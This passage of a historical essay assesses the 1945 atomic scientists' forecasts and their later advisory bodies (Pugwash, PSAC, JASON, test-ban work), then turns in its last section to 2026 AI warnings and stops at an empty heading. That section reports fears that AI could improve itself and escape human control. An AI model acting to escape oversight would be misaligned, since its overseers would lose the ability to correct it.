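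Stalin made Soviet atomic policy himself and gave his diplomats little freedom, and American scientists risked trouble at home if they tried to reach him. Szilard published an open letter in the *Bulletin* asking Stalin to speak directly to the American people. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting him under a law against private negotiation with foreign governments, although he had only published the letter and never delivered it to the Soviet Union.

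## How accurate the 1945 predictions were

The scientists argued for international control because they predicted that, without it, other countries would build atomic bombs, an arms race would follow, and there would probably be a war in which cities had no defence. Governments failed to agree on control, so we can compare these predictions with what happened.

To score a forecast, we need to know what the forecaster expected, by when, and how sure they were. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, and someone who says only that a thing "may" happen can claim to have been right whether or not it does. Franck and colleagues made early versions of many of the movement's forecasts in their report of June 1945. They usually said what they expected, and often by when, but seldom how sure they were.

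Bush once gave a date, but the event he predicted was too vague to score. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, written while Roosevelt was alive, he feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to work on the bomb in secret and might lead to a clash, "say 20 years from now". The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 roughly fits, but so would almost any serious quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union, which were at odds for most of that time.

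### The date of the Soviet bomb

Franck and colleagues wrote that after the first demonstration of an atomic weapon, other nations might need "three or four years to overcome our present head start". The world first saw the bomb at Hiroshima in August 1945, so the forecast pointed to a date between August 1948 and August 1949. It was narrowly correct. According to von Hippel, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the Trinity test.

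Most of the other estimates below come from the intelligence historian Vince Houghton. In *(W)Archives*, Houghton (2014) used the minutes of the Interim Committee's meeting with four industrialists on 1 June 1945. Gosling gives the committee's own conclusion. The industrialists estimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a plant for making bomb material, which is only part of the work of making a bomb.

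| Forecaster | Forecast | Compared with the test of August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee, June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | Right, at the end of the range |
| George Bucher, Westinghouse, June 1945 | At least three years for an electromagnetic plant, with German help | Consistent |
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont, June 1945 | At least four or five years for a plutonium plant, with the basic plans | Nearly right |
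| James Rafferty, Union Carbide, June 1945 | At least ten years for a gas diffusion plant, without American knowledge | Too long as a guide to the bomb |
| Interim Committee, June 1945 | American lead of three to ten years in production plants | Right, but a wide range |
| Groves, at the end of the war | Twenty years | About 16 years too late |
| Groves, June 1948 | At least ten years from Japan's surrender, even with complete blueprints | About six years too late |
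| US intelligence, before the test | 1953 | Almost four years too late |
| Truman | Never | Wrong |

Estimates ranged from three years to never, so somebody was bound to be close, and one accurate prediction is weak evidence of skill. The forecasters' reasons are better evidence of it.

### Why the estimates differed

Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940, and Franck's group judged them experienced enough to retrace the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. The group also expected secrecy to weaken in peacetime, as people from the project scattered to universities and kept working on related problems.

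The group said much less about how a country damaged by war would build the factories. The only timescale they gave was the roughly three years that the first stage of production had taken the United States under wartime pressure. The estimate of three or four years for other countries looks like that figure plus a small allowance. It fit the Soviet Union, where Stalin soon gave the bomb top priority, but a government that wanted the bomb less would have taken longer.

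Groves knew better than almost anyone how much industrial capacity the American bomb had required, and he asked company executives whether the Soviets could match it. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the Hanford plutonium works. Read recalled an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow, where Soviet workers did their jobs so poorly that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". He told Groves that the Soviets would not live long enough to copy Hanford, even if they had the plans.

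The industrialists who met the Interim Committee were almost as dismissive of Soviet abilities. Carpenter said that DuPont had needed 10,000 to 15,000 other companies to finish Hanford on time. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that Soviet factories could make equipment precise enough for a plant like his. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used more than five million barriers, delicate screens that separate the two main forms of uranium. Rafferty thought the Soviets would need five years just to develop one.

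Houghton writes that Groves became more confident in his twenty-year estimate as each man spoke, but he should have become less confident. Every estimate he heard that gave a number of years was ten years or less, and the ten-year estimate covered only one process. The Americans had used several processes, but another country needed only one that worked. Carpenter's estimate for a plutonium plant turned out to be close to the time the whole Soviet project took.

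Groves repeated the argument publicly in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948. He wrote that the diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 construction drawings and that the plans for Oak Ridge would weigh more than 230 tons. These figures are good measures of the American effort, but Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to do the work in the same way. Houghton calls this mistake "mirror-imaging".

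Groves also believed that the United States controlled the world's uranium supply. Franck's group had already rejected that idea. They conceded that the largest known deposits were in Western hands, but Czechoslovakia had old mines and the Soviet Union was known to be extracting radium, which occurs in uranium ore. They thought a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was very unlikely to lack large reserves. They didn't know where Soviet uranium would come from, but their forecast didn't depend on knowing.

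### The official estimate of 1953

American intelligence officials had more information than the Chicago group of 1945 and four more years to watch, yet they predicted the date of the Soviet bomb less accurately. Houghton (2013) writes in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on atomic intelligence, that they agreed with political and military leaders that 1953 was the "earliest probable" date. His later article calls 1953 the "most probable" date. The wording affects how wrong the prediction was, because a test in 1949 contradicts an earliest date of 1953, but someone who thinks 1953 most likely may still allow some chance of a test four years before.

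The dissertation also includes American scientists in the consensus on 1953. If that is right, credit for the successful predictions of 1945 belongs to Franck's committee and the people who agreed with it, not to scientists as a profession.

Houghton blames the failure largely on the dismantling of wartime intelligence. The Alsos mission had followed the Allied armies into Germany, seized scientists and papers, and found that the German bomb project barely existed. The Army disbanded it on 15 October 1945. Truman had already abolished the Office of Strategic Services, the main wartime spy agency, and divided its staff between two departments. The remaining analysts worked in separate agencies and guessed at Soviet progress from what the Americans and Germans had done.

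Officials thought a Soviet bomb was years, perhaps decades, away, so they were slow to rebuild the system that might have helped them correct that forecast.

### What spying contributed

The Soviet Union did not have to repeat all the American work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 that he had passed on secrets, including the design of the Nagasaki bomb. One could therefore argue that the scientists got the date right only because of a theft they had not foreseen.

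In 1946, Acheson's committee, which included Groves, roughly estimated how much time another country would save if the United States disclosed the facts it might have to reveal during talks at the United Nations. In a letter published with the plan by Barnard and colleagues, the committee said it thought disclosure might save as much as a year for a country otherwise able to build atomic weapons within five years. Fuchs gave away a working design, which is more than the committee had in mind, so his disclosures may have saved more time.

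If spying saved one year, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without it in about 1950, and if it saved two years, in about 1951. Both dates fall outside the range of three or four years, but they fit the looser statement, which Franck's group made more than once, that the monopoly could not last "more than a few years". Groves's first estimate would have been close to the truth without spying only if spying saved about 16 years. Spying does not explain the error in his second estimate, because he had said that the Soviets could not get a bomb within a decade even with complete blueprints.

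The scientists misjudged spying, but this affected their advice more than their predicted date. Their fallback advice was to postpone any demonstration if a treaty was unlikely, because they assumed that other nations would then enter the race reluctantly and by guesswork. Stalin had already started a programme because of what his spies told him, without waiting for proof. Delay might still have kept it at a lower priority.

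### The arms race

The Franck Report predicted that, without an international agreement, the nuclear arms race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. This was accurate for the Soviet Union, where Stalin raised the priority of the bomb programme after Hiroshima. It was much less accurate at first for the United States, which mostly relied on having built the bomb first for the first year or so, and still had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946.

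Over a longer period, the forecast was too low. The heaviest attack the group described would have used ten tons of atomic explosive, enough for roughly 500 bombs of the size they expected. According to von Hippel, when the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, each was building toward 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles alone.

The group also thought that other nations might catch up with the United States in eight to ten years, or by about 1955, if the Americans kept working hard. The group did not say whether it meant the number of bombs, their power or the knowledge to make them. The forecast cannot be scored because its accuracy depends on which of these the group meant.

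The largest technical error Franck's group made was to underestimate the power of a single bomb. They expected that in ten years a bomb might have the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT, and that larger ones, still weighing less than a ton, might destroy over ten square miles of a city. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had already estimated 5,000 to 20,000 tons for the first bombs and perhaps 100,000 tons eventually. Franck's group, who worked in Chicago, probably knew less about bomb design because Army rules kept each laboratory to its own tasks. Both estimates were far too low. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini in 1954 had the force of 15 million tons, 750 times the group's 20,000-ton figure.

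So the group did not simply exaggerate. They underestimated both the size of the weapons and how many of them governments would want.

### War, dispersed cities and defence

The forecast of war has been the least accurate. The Franck Report said that an unrestricted arms race "must lead to total mutual destruction", although its summary said only that the race was "likely" to lead to war. It gave no date for either. The race took place without the world government that some scientists thought necessary, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Any claim that war must come soon was therefore wrong, but the claim that it will come eventually has not been settled and may never be.

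The group had considered whether fear of retaliation would keep the peace, and rejected the idea for military reasons. An attacker could hide bombs in every major American city in advance and set them off together. The United States would then have to retaliate with aircraft against a country whose industry and people were spread over a vast area. An enemy that felt outnumbered might be overwhelmingly tempted to strike first.

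This reasoning depended on the weapons of 1945 and gave little weight to the chance that a country might later be able to survive a first strike with enough weapons left to destroy the attacker. Many people credit that ability with preventing war between the superpowers, though luck may have contributed too. Groves had predicted the opposite, that a continued American lead would greatly increase the chances of world peace. The great powers did stay at peace, but that does not show that the American lead was the reason, and the lead shrank.

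The scientists were more specific about dispersal. If there was no agreement, they thought the only apparent way to protect the country was to scatter its essential industries and the people of its largest cities, so that an attacker could find no 500 square miles worth destroying. They gave the area of the United States as about six million square miles, well over its true size, but the error hardly affects the argument. Szilard later told senators that the move would cost $20 billion a year for ten years, in total a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project, whereas the Soviet Union could disperse in two or three years.

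The United States never attempted anything on that scale, and its cities have survived without it. The group had said that dispersal would help only while bombs remained scarce, so the reason for it disappeared once there were thousands of far more powerful warheads. The claim was wrong about what the country would be forced to do, but right about how vulnerable cities were.

The claim that there was no defence has held up better, especially in Franck and colleagues' careful version, that science could not promise efficient protection. When President Lyndon Johnson decided in 1967 to deploy missile defences, his science advisers said that an enemy could easily counter the system. The treaty of 1972 and a protocol of 1974 then limited each superpower to 100 interceptors at one site, far fewer than the warheads they would have faced. The treaty does not prove that defence was impossible, because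 governments had partly chosen to remain undefended, but they made that choice after scientists had explained that cheap decoys could defeat an interceptor.

### Whether being right helped

American intelligence discovered the Soviet test in September 1949. The test confirmed the scientists' forecast, but by von Hippel's account it brought them suspicion rather than influence. The movement's influence had already faded as the public lost interest and its members went back to research and teaching. Officials then took the test as a sign that someone had given away the secret, and began looking for a traitor among the atomic scientists.

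The scientists replied that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the main secret, and that an official report commissioned by Groves had described how the United States enriched uranium and made plutonium. But officials who had never accepted this argument attributed the Soviet test to theft, and Fuchs's confession the next year showed that secrets had been stolen. The FBI closely watched scientists who favoured arms control agreements, and the Federation of American Scientists declined until its revival in 1970.

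The government still wanted scientific advice. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) record that on 21 October its planners, who were reviewing international control, consulted the physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother. He urged closer cooperation with Britain and Canada, partly because British scientists could help detect activity in Russia. Compton was already in government, directing a research board at the Defense Department, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the planners were rewarding the people who had got the date right.

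Listeners may give little credit for a correct forecast when they have another explanation for the result. Any credit also came too late for its main purpose, because the scientists had wanted officials to act on the forecast while the United States still had an atomic monopoly to bargain with.

### From capability to catastrophe

Skill at forecasting the Soviet bomb is only modest evidence of skill at forecasting nuclear war. The bomb depended on physics that the forecasters understood and on a single government's determination to build one, while a war would depend on what several governments did in crises over many decades, with weapons nobody had yet designed.

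The scientists' accurate prediction of when the Soviets would get the bomb still matters, because a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was possible only if both had it. By the end of 1949, nobody could still dismiss the danger on the grounds that the Soviets would take twenty years or never succeed. The Soviet bomb made the catastrophe the scientists feared more likely.

The eighty years without nuclear war are also weaker evidence against the predictions than they may seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent each year, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been about 45 per cent, so the actual record would be unsurprising. With a yearly risk of 5 per cent, the chance would have been about 2 per cent. The scientists of 1945 rarely said whether they thought war was almost certain within a few years or thought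 the risk was small each year but unacceptable over a lifetime. The record is strong evidence against the first view but hardly any against the second.

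## Lasting organisations and scientific advisers inside government

By 1950 most of the groups that atomic scientists had founded after the war were gone or very weak. But a few survived, scientists started new ones, and from the late 1950s presidents brought scientists back into government as advisers.

Scientists outside government could speak freely in public, but they did not see secret information, so officials could always reply that these scientists lacked the full facts. Advisers inside government saw the secrets and met the people who made decisions, and in exchange they kept quiet about much of what they knew and usually about their advice.

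### The Federation and the Council for a Livable World

The Federation of American Scientists barely existed by 1969, when its budget was about $7,000 and volunteers did most of the work. In 1970 the mathematician Jeremy Stone became its president, and for the next five years he was its only employee. By the 1990s it had about a dozen staff, mostly professional analysts rather than the famous scientists it had once relied on. Its analysts estimate how many nuclear weapons each country has, and the *Bulletin*, which also survived, publishes their figures every year. This work has done much to meet the atomic scientists' old demand that the public should have the facts.

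Stone also argued with the Soviets in person. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down missiles with weapons based partly in space. The Soviets held that there could be no disarmament if the United States went ahead. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone told his listeners to reverse that argument. He said Americans would stop supporting Star Wars if both countries were already cutting their missiles (quoted in Matthew Evangelista, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, 2023).

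It was good political advice from someone who knew Congress, but his speech alone is not evidence that the advice changed Soviet policy. Soviet leaders were also getting advice at home, where the physicist Roald Sagdeev led several studies that advised against copying Reagan's programme and recommended much cheaper ways to defeat it, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

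In 1962 Szilard tried a different kind of outside pressure by founding the Council for a Livable World, which asked supporters to give money to Senate candidates who favoured arms control. The Senate has to approve treaties, and states with few voters elect as many senators as large ones, so a modest sum could have a large effect. As with any campaign donor, the Council's influence is hard to measure, because a senator who won with its help might have won anyway and had usually favoured arms control before receiving the money.

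### Pugwash

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs gave scientists a way to talk to people in Moscow, which the movement of 1945 had lacked. Their first secretary general was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. In 1955 he helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell find eminent scientists to sign a manifesto, which called on scientists from around the world to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Einstein endorsed it shortly before he died. A businessman, Cyrus Eaton, paid for the first meeting, held in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

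In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani treats the conferences as the standard example of Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between people from rival countries who can take ideas home to their governments. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other. The Soviet government hoped to use the meetings for propaganda, so it chose its delegates and tried to control what they said. The delegates had to satisfy their government while convincing Western scientists that they were interested in compromise.

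Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, made the largest claim for the Pugwash conferences. In September 1972 he drafted a report on their first fifteen years, which Evangelista found in the Academy's archive. It listed six agreements that he thought had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Millionshchikov had helped to run the conferences and was reporting to the institution that sponsored them, so he had reason to give them generous credit. But he worded the claim carefully, writing that governments had later examined several of the proposals and used them in working out treaties. That could be true even if the governments would have reached the same agreements without them.

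In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that such groups had more than a negligible effect on the Cold War, though many observers think otherwise. Physics Today's review of the book finds his case powerful, partly because officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The best test of his case is the ABM Treaty, because historians can trace one argument from American scientists to their Soviet colleagues and part of the way to Soviet leaders.

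### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The argument was that defending a country against nuclear missiles could make it less safe. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, the cheapest response for its rival would be to build more of them. Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each government a reason to strike first, because they would work better against the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike than against a full attack.

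American specialists worked this out among themselves. They were a good example of what Haas called an epistemic community, because they shared theories about how nuclear war might start and a policy that followed from them. Around 1960 a seminar on arms control at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) included Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and threats, and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist. It also included McGeorge Bundy, Walt Rostow and Henry Kissinger, who each later became national security adviser to a president.

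Soviet scientists did not at first accept the case against missile defence. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change credited informal meetings he attended in between. These contacts led to the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that Doty organised with Millionshchikov. Rani thinks the extra meetings were crucial, because Americans could return to the argument several times with people who had come to trust them. Soviet scientists could also have read the case in American journals, but there it concerned American interests, not Soviet ones.

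There is very little direct evidence of scientists appealing to Soviet leaders, who could also have heard the argument from American officials before and during the treaty negotiations. Soviet participants did have personal and professional links to the leadership, which took some interest in the talks. In 1967 it noticed that a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official had disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December.

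Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement, and they may already have decided that missile defence would not work. In that case, they were giving up little and would probably have signed without any advice from Pugwash. But if they were still hopeful about the technology, the scientists' argument may have been crucial. Rani considers these two possibilities about equally likely. That estimate is reasonable given the evidence, but it only weakly supports her conclusion that the case proves Track II talks can have very large effects. A historian of arms control who commented on her study also warned against choosing a case because it was a success. Rani replied that she wanted to know the most such talks could achieve, not what they usually achieve.

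Evangelista says that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, because the leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. A Soviet adviser could change national policy by persuading a few men, but if those men refused, he had no independent legislature or press to turn to.

### PSAC, ACDA and JASON

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind in science. President Dwight Eisenhower responded partly by bringing scientists into the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Most of its members were university scientists who served part-time. They could study almost any technical question that concerned the president, including those about secret weapons, and give him an opinion from outside the armed forces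 and the AEC. But they had no authority over either, so they could stop a weapon only by persuading the president to stop it.

JASON followed in 1960, meant to give a younger generation of scientists a role in defence like the one their teachers had in the Second World War. It has had between 30 and 60 members, mostly academics, who study technical problems for the government, often in secret. JASON belonged to no department, which helped its members give unwelcome answers, but officials could ignore its reports.

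Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961, at the request of President John F. Kennedy. ACDA was permanent and had its own staff, so it could prepare for negotiations and keep working on them when the president was busy. Its director advised the president and the Secretary of State, and could argue within the government against a new weapon, but could not overrule the Defense Department. In 1999 the government merged the agency into the State Department.

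None of the three could block anything alone. The AEC of 1946 had owned the laboratories and, for a while, the bombs, but the new advisers had only access and expertise, and depended on an official who was willing to listen.

### The Geneva experts and the partial test ban

The test ban of 1963 needed both kinds of scientist. Hydrogen bomb tests threw radioactive material high into the atmosphere, and it fell slowly over the whole world. The Japanese fishermen caught near the Bikini test of 1954 were obviously ill, but nobody could see the much smaller amounts that reached everyone else, so scientists had to measure them. Von Hippel describes a project in St. Louis that collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium.

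Other scientists calculated the harm from nuclear testing. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that Rotblat showed the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released. The chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on his country's hydrogen bomb, separately estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would cause millions of cases of serious illness over thousands of years. In 1957 Pauling and his allies gathered the signatures of 11,000 scientists against testing. Three years later a Senate subcommittee summoned him and asked whether Communists had helped collect them.

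Public alarm gave governments a reason to consider a test ban, but neither superpower would accept one unless it could catch the other cheating. In the summer of 1958 scientists from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide whether a ban could be monitored, leaving politicians to decide whether to have one. They agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear explosions. The conference made it harder for officials to dismiss a ban as impossible, and political negotiations began that autumn. The three countries that then had nuclear weapons stopped testing while they talked, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

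The experts could not always tell a small underground explosion from a small earthquake on a seismograph, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. American scientists who worried about hidden tests made the problem look worse. The number of visits needed depended on how much risk of cheating a government would accept, which was not a scientific question. The Soviet government would not allow as many visits as the United States demanded.

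Sakharov used his position inside the Soviet programme to press for restraint. At a 1961 meeting with the programme's leaders, he told Premier Nikita Khrushchev that most of the large tests planned were unnecessary. Sakharov recalled Khrushchev saying that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

Two years later Khrushchev and Kennedy signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty did not require inspectors, because other countries could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance. The Cuban missile crisis, which came in between, probably did more than any scientist's advice to change Khrushchev's mind. The scientists had more effect on what the treaty covered. Without their measurements, few people outside the test areas would have known they had anything to fear from fallout, and governments would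 have had less reason to ban atmospheric tests first. Gronlund also credits Pugwash with laying the groundwork for the treaty, though she gives no example of a proposal from the conferences that ended up in its text.

France and China did not sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, so fallout did not end at once.

In the 1980s private scientists helped to overcome the old obstacle of inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but Reagan's administration would not join him. Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov then suggested to von Hippel that an outside group could check that the tests had stopped. By July 1986 American seismologists, working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation, had set up a station near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Supporters of a test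 ban in Congress could now point to Americans monitoring Soviet territory with Soviet consent. In 1992 Congress halted American tests for as long as other countries did not test. The seismologists had done something that their own government had declined to do, though none of it would have been possible without Gorbachev, and von Hippel, who took part in the work, may overrate it.

Inside advisers mattered again before President Bill Clinton signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996. Critics had argued that the United States might one day need to test its weapons. JASON studied the technical details in 1995 and found no reason for the United States to refuse to sign, provided that it could withdraw if its supreme national interest required a test. Gronlund says the study strongly influenced Clinton's decision. The Senate later refused to approve the treaty, which has never come into force,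 although the United States has kept to it.

### JASON's study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In March 1967 four JASON scientists finished a secret report on whether the United States should use small nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, they decided to study the question because they were appalled by a chance remark. In the spring of 1966 one of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had heard a senior Pentagon official say it might be good "to toss in a nuke from time to time", to keep the enemy guessing.

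Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, is less sure where the idea came from. He thinks Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, or his aide John McNaughton may have raised it when they agreed to support JASON's work on the war. So it is unclear whether the scientists raised the question themselves or were answering one from officials.

In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) left out moral judgements as far as they could. They considered only attacks on military targets and asked whether these would help the United States to win. The four men spent a combined three months of working time on the study and called most of their conclusions tentative.

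They found that the weapons were poorly suited to the war in Vietnam. In war games, each nuclear strike killed or wounded about 100 enemy soldiers, but the games were based on large armies meeting in open battle. In Vietnam the enemy moved in small groups under trees, and finding them was harder than destroying them. In one exercise, a spotter plane made eight flights over a set of military targets and found none of them.

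Nuclear explosions could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but the enemy could reopen most of the trails in about a month. Further strikes would achieve much less, since "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the bombing campaign against North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would have taken about 3,000 weapons a year.

American forces were much better targets because they were packed into 14 bases that enemy units could approach on foot. If the Soviet Union or China had supplied the weapons, about 100 bombs, each with the explosive force of 10,000 tons of TNT, would have essentially destroyed the American ability to fight in Vietnam if delivered together. The United States therefore had more to lose than to gain from a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The study also warned that guerrillas elsewhere might acquire them, and judged that the political effects of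 using them first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*).

This was a clever way to argue against nuclear weapons in a department that was trying to win a war, because officials who had no patience for moral objections still had to care whether their own bases would survive. Its weakness was that the same reasoning would have favoured using nuclear weapons if the calculations had shown that they would work well.

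The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the study probably deserves only a little of the credit. Dyson and colleagues wrote at its start that military experts and the public already widely agreed that the political harm of using them would outweigh any military advantage. Their detailed analysis confirmed that view. Levi, in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, writes that officials shelved the idea after the report, but that we do not know how seriously they had considered it. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War*, gives weight to another explanation, a growing taboo that made nuclear weapons seem illegitimate. The study may have made it easier to argue against any official who was tempted to use them, which would have been useful even if the risk of their use was small.

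### The cost of access

The study's secrecy gave JASON a worse reputation than it deserved. The study's title and authors became publicly known soon after it was first distributed, and some people got the impression that JASON had played a more sinister part in the Vietnam War than it had. Dyson wrote in a commentary for the Nautilus Institute that he could not explain what the report contained while it remained classified. The institute obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Pentagon took 19 years to respond to the request. The report became public in March 2003, decades after the war had ended. A senator arguing against first use of nuclear weapons then cited it in Congress, according to the Congressional Record (2003).

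JASON's members disagreed about whether to work on the Vietnam War at all. Dyson recalled that some saw it as a military problem they could help to solve, and others as a nasty business that the United States could best end by winning. Some wanted nothing to do with it. JASON's best-known contribution was work on an electronic barrier of sensors and mines to stop North Vietnamese troops and supplies from reaching the south. An adviser who hoped to restrain the government might therefore also be asked to help it fight.

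When private advice failed to stop missile defence, insiders campaigned against it in public. Johnson decided in 1967 to deploy a system, overruling his science advisers. In March 1968 two senior advisers, Hans Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool it. They could make much of the case from ordinary physics. A cheap, light decoy can travel alongside a heavy warhead in space because there is no air to slow it.

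The article might have had little effect if the Army had not chosen to put many of the nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. People in the suburbs protested. Near Chicago, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory gave them fact sheets and spoke at meetings, and Defense Department officials who came to explain the project faced a well-informed and angry audience. The Nixon administration cancelled the plan in March 1969. Gronlund presents this as a victory for the protesters, but von Hippel points out that Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only because the vice president broke a tie, and Nixon's officials concluded that they should trade the system away in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

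Having been insiders helped Bethe and Garwin make their case, and they had more effect once they made it in public. But a president who sees his advisers argue against his policy may stop wanting advisers. Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973, after scientists connected with it had publicly opposed his administration. It is hard to know how much their opposition influenced him, since he may also have found the committee of little use. Either way, PSAC was vulnerable because it served one person. ACDA, which Congress had established by law, lasted until 1999. JASON has survived several changes of sponsor, but its standing has been uncertain since the Defense Department ended its contract in 2019.

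Scientists outside government could also lose some of their independence by accepting its money. In 1985 the Star Wars office began giving grants to universities and said openly that it was "trying to sell something to Congress". It thought research at a place like MIT would make the programme look more real. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged not to apply for or accept the money. Gronlund, who helped report the results of the pledge, says expert opposition damaged the programme politically before Clinton cancelled it in 1993. But the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 had already removed the programme's main purpose.

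### Ending the arms race or managing it

Critics, including the historian Paul Rubinson, object that the advisers helped governments manage the arms race when they should have tried to end it. There is a lot of evidence for this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to test nuclear weapons underground after 1963. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, but the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly, and Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty. Advisers also had a personal reason to propose modest measures, because officials were more likely to consult them again if their last proposal had been acceptable.

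Modest measures can also weaken the demand for larger ones. The partial test ban removed most of the fallout, which had given people direct evidence of the arms race in their children's teeth. Boyer describes how Americans worried much less about nuclear war in the years after the treaty, while both superpowers went on building weapons. Other events contributed to the decline in worry, but a campaigner for disarmament could reasonably think that the treaty had taken away the movement's best argument.

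The advisers' defenders can reply that nobody was offering to end the arms race. The scientists had asked for that in 1946, when only one country had the bomb, and did not get it. The partial treaties did some good in the meantime, because people absorbed less radioactive material and the 1972 agreements improved relations between the superpowers and made later negotiations easier.

The objection depends on whether governments would have accepted a stronger agreement if advisers had refused to help with weaker ones. The best opportunity was probably the full test ban that governments discussed between 1958 and 1963, when public worry was high and all three nuclear powers had stopped testing for a time. But those talks failed over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. Scientists in Washington could have persuaded their own government to ask for fewer, but they had no way to make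 the Soviet government open its territory, which it did not do until Gorbachev came to power.

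## AI researchers' warnings and how far the comparison holds

AI researchers have warned for several years that the technology they are building could escape human control or help people kill on a huge scale. By autumn 2026, the heads of some of the companies that employ them were giving similar warnings. Governments and companies have responded, but as with the Franck Report, judging the warnings' effect requires asking what would have happened without them.

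### The warnings

Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some of the leading scientists in machine learning signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cite the statement as an example of how readily people compared AI to nuclear weapons. The signers named a goal but no way to reach it, whereas Franck's group had proposed a demonstration and two methods of control. Other open letters asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems, or called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human.

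In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. His resignation drew attention to AI safety (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to coordinate how fast they advance frontier AI, the most capable systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to *'China has no guardrails'* in the Financial Express. Several of the people running the AI projects therefore gave the warning themselves, whereas the Army had told the atomic scientists to keep quiet in 1945.

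Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, followed on 22 November. An Anthropic employee had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, often considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics, with help from Claude, the company's AI system. Giella (2026) reported Wang's reaction in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, before anyone had checked the proof. Wang reasoned that AI research is less demanding than such a proof, so AI could soon automate it and improve itself without human help. He found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

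Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, wrote that many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann Hypothesis, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He may be right about the difficulty, but people feared the bomb because of what it did to cities. A proof, if it holds, is much stronger evidence that AI is very capable than that people will lose control of it.

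### What companies and the White House did

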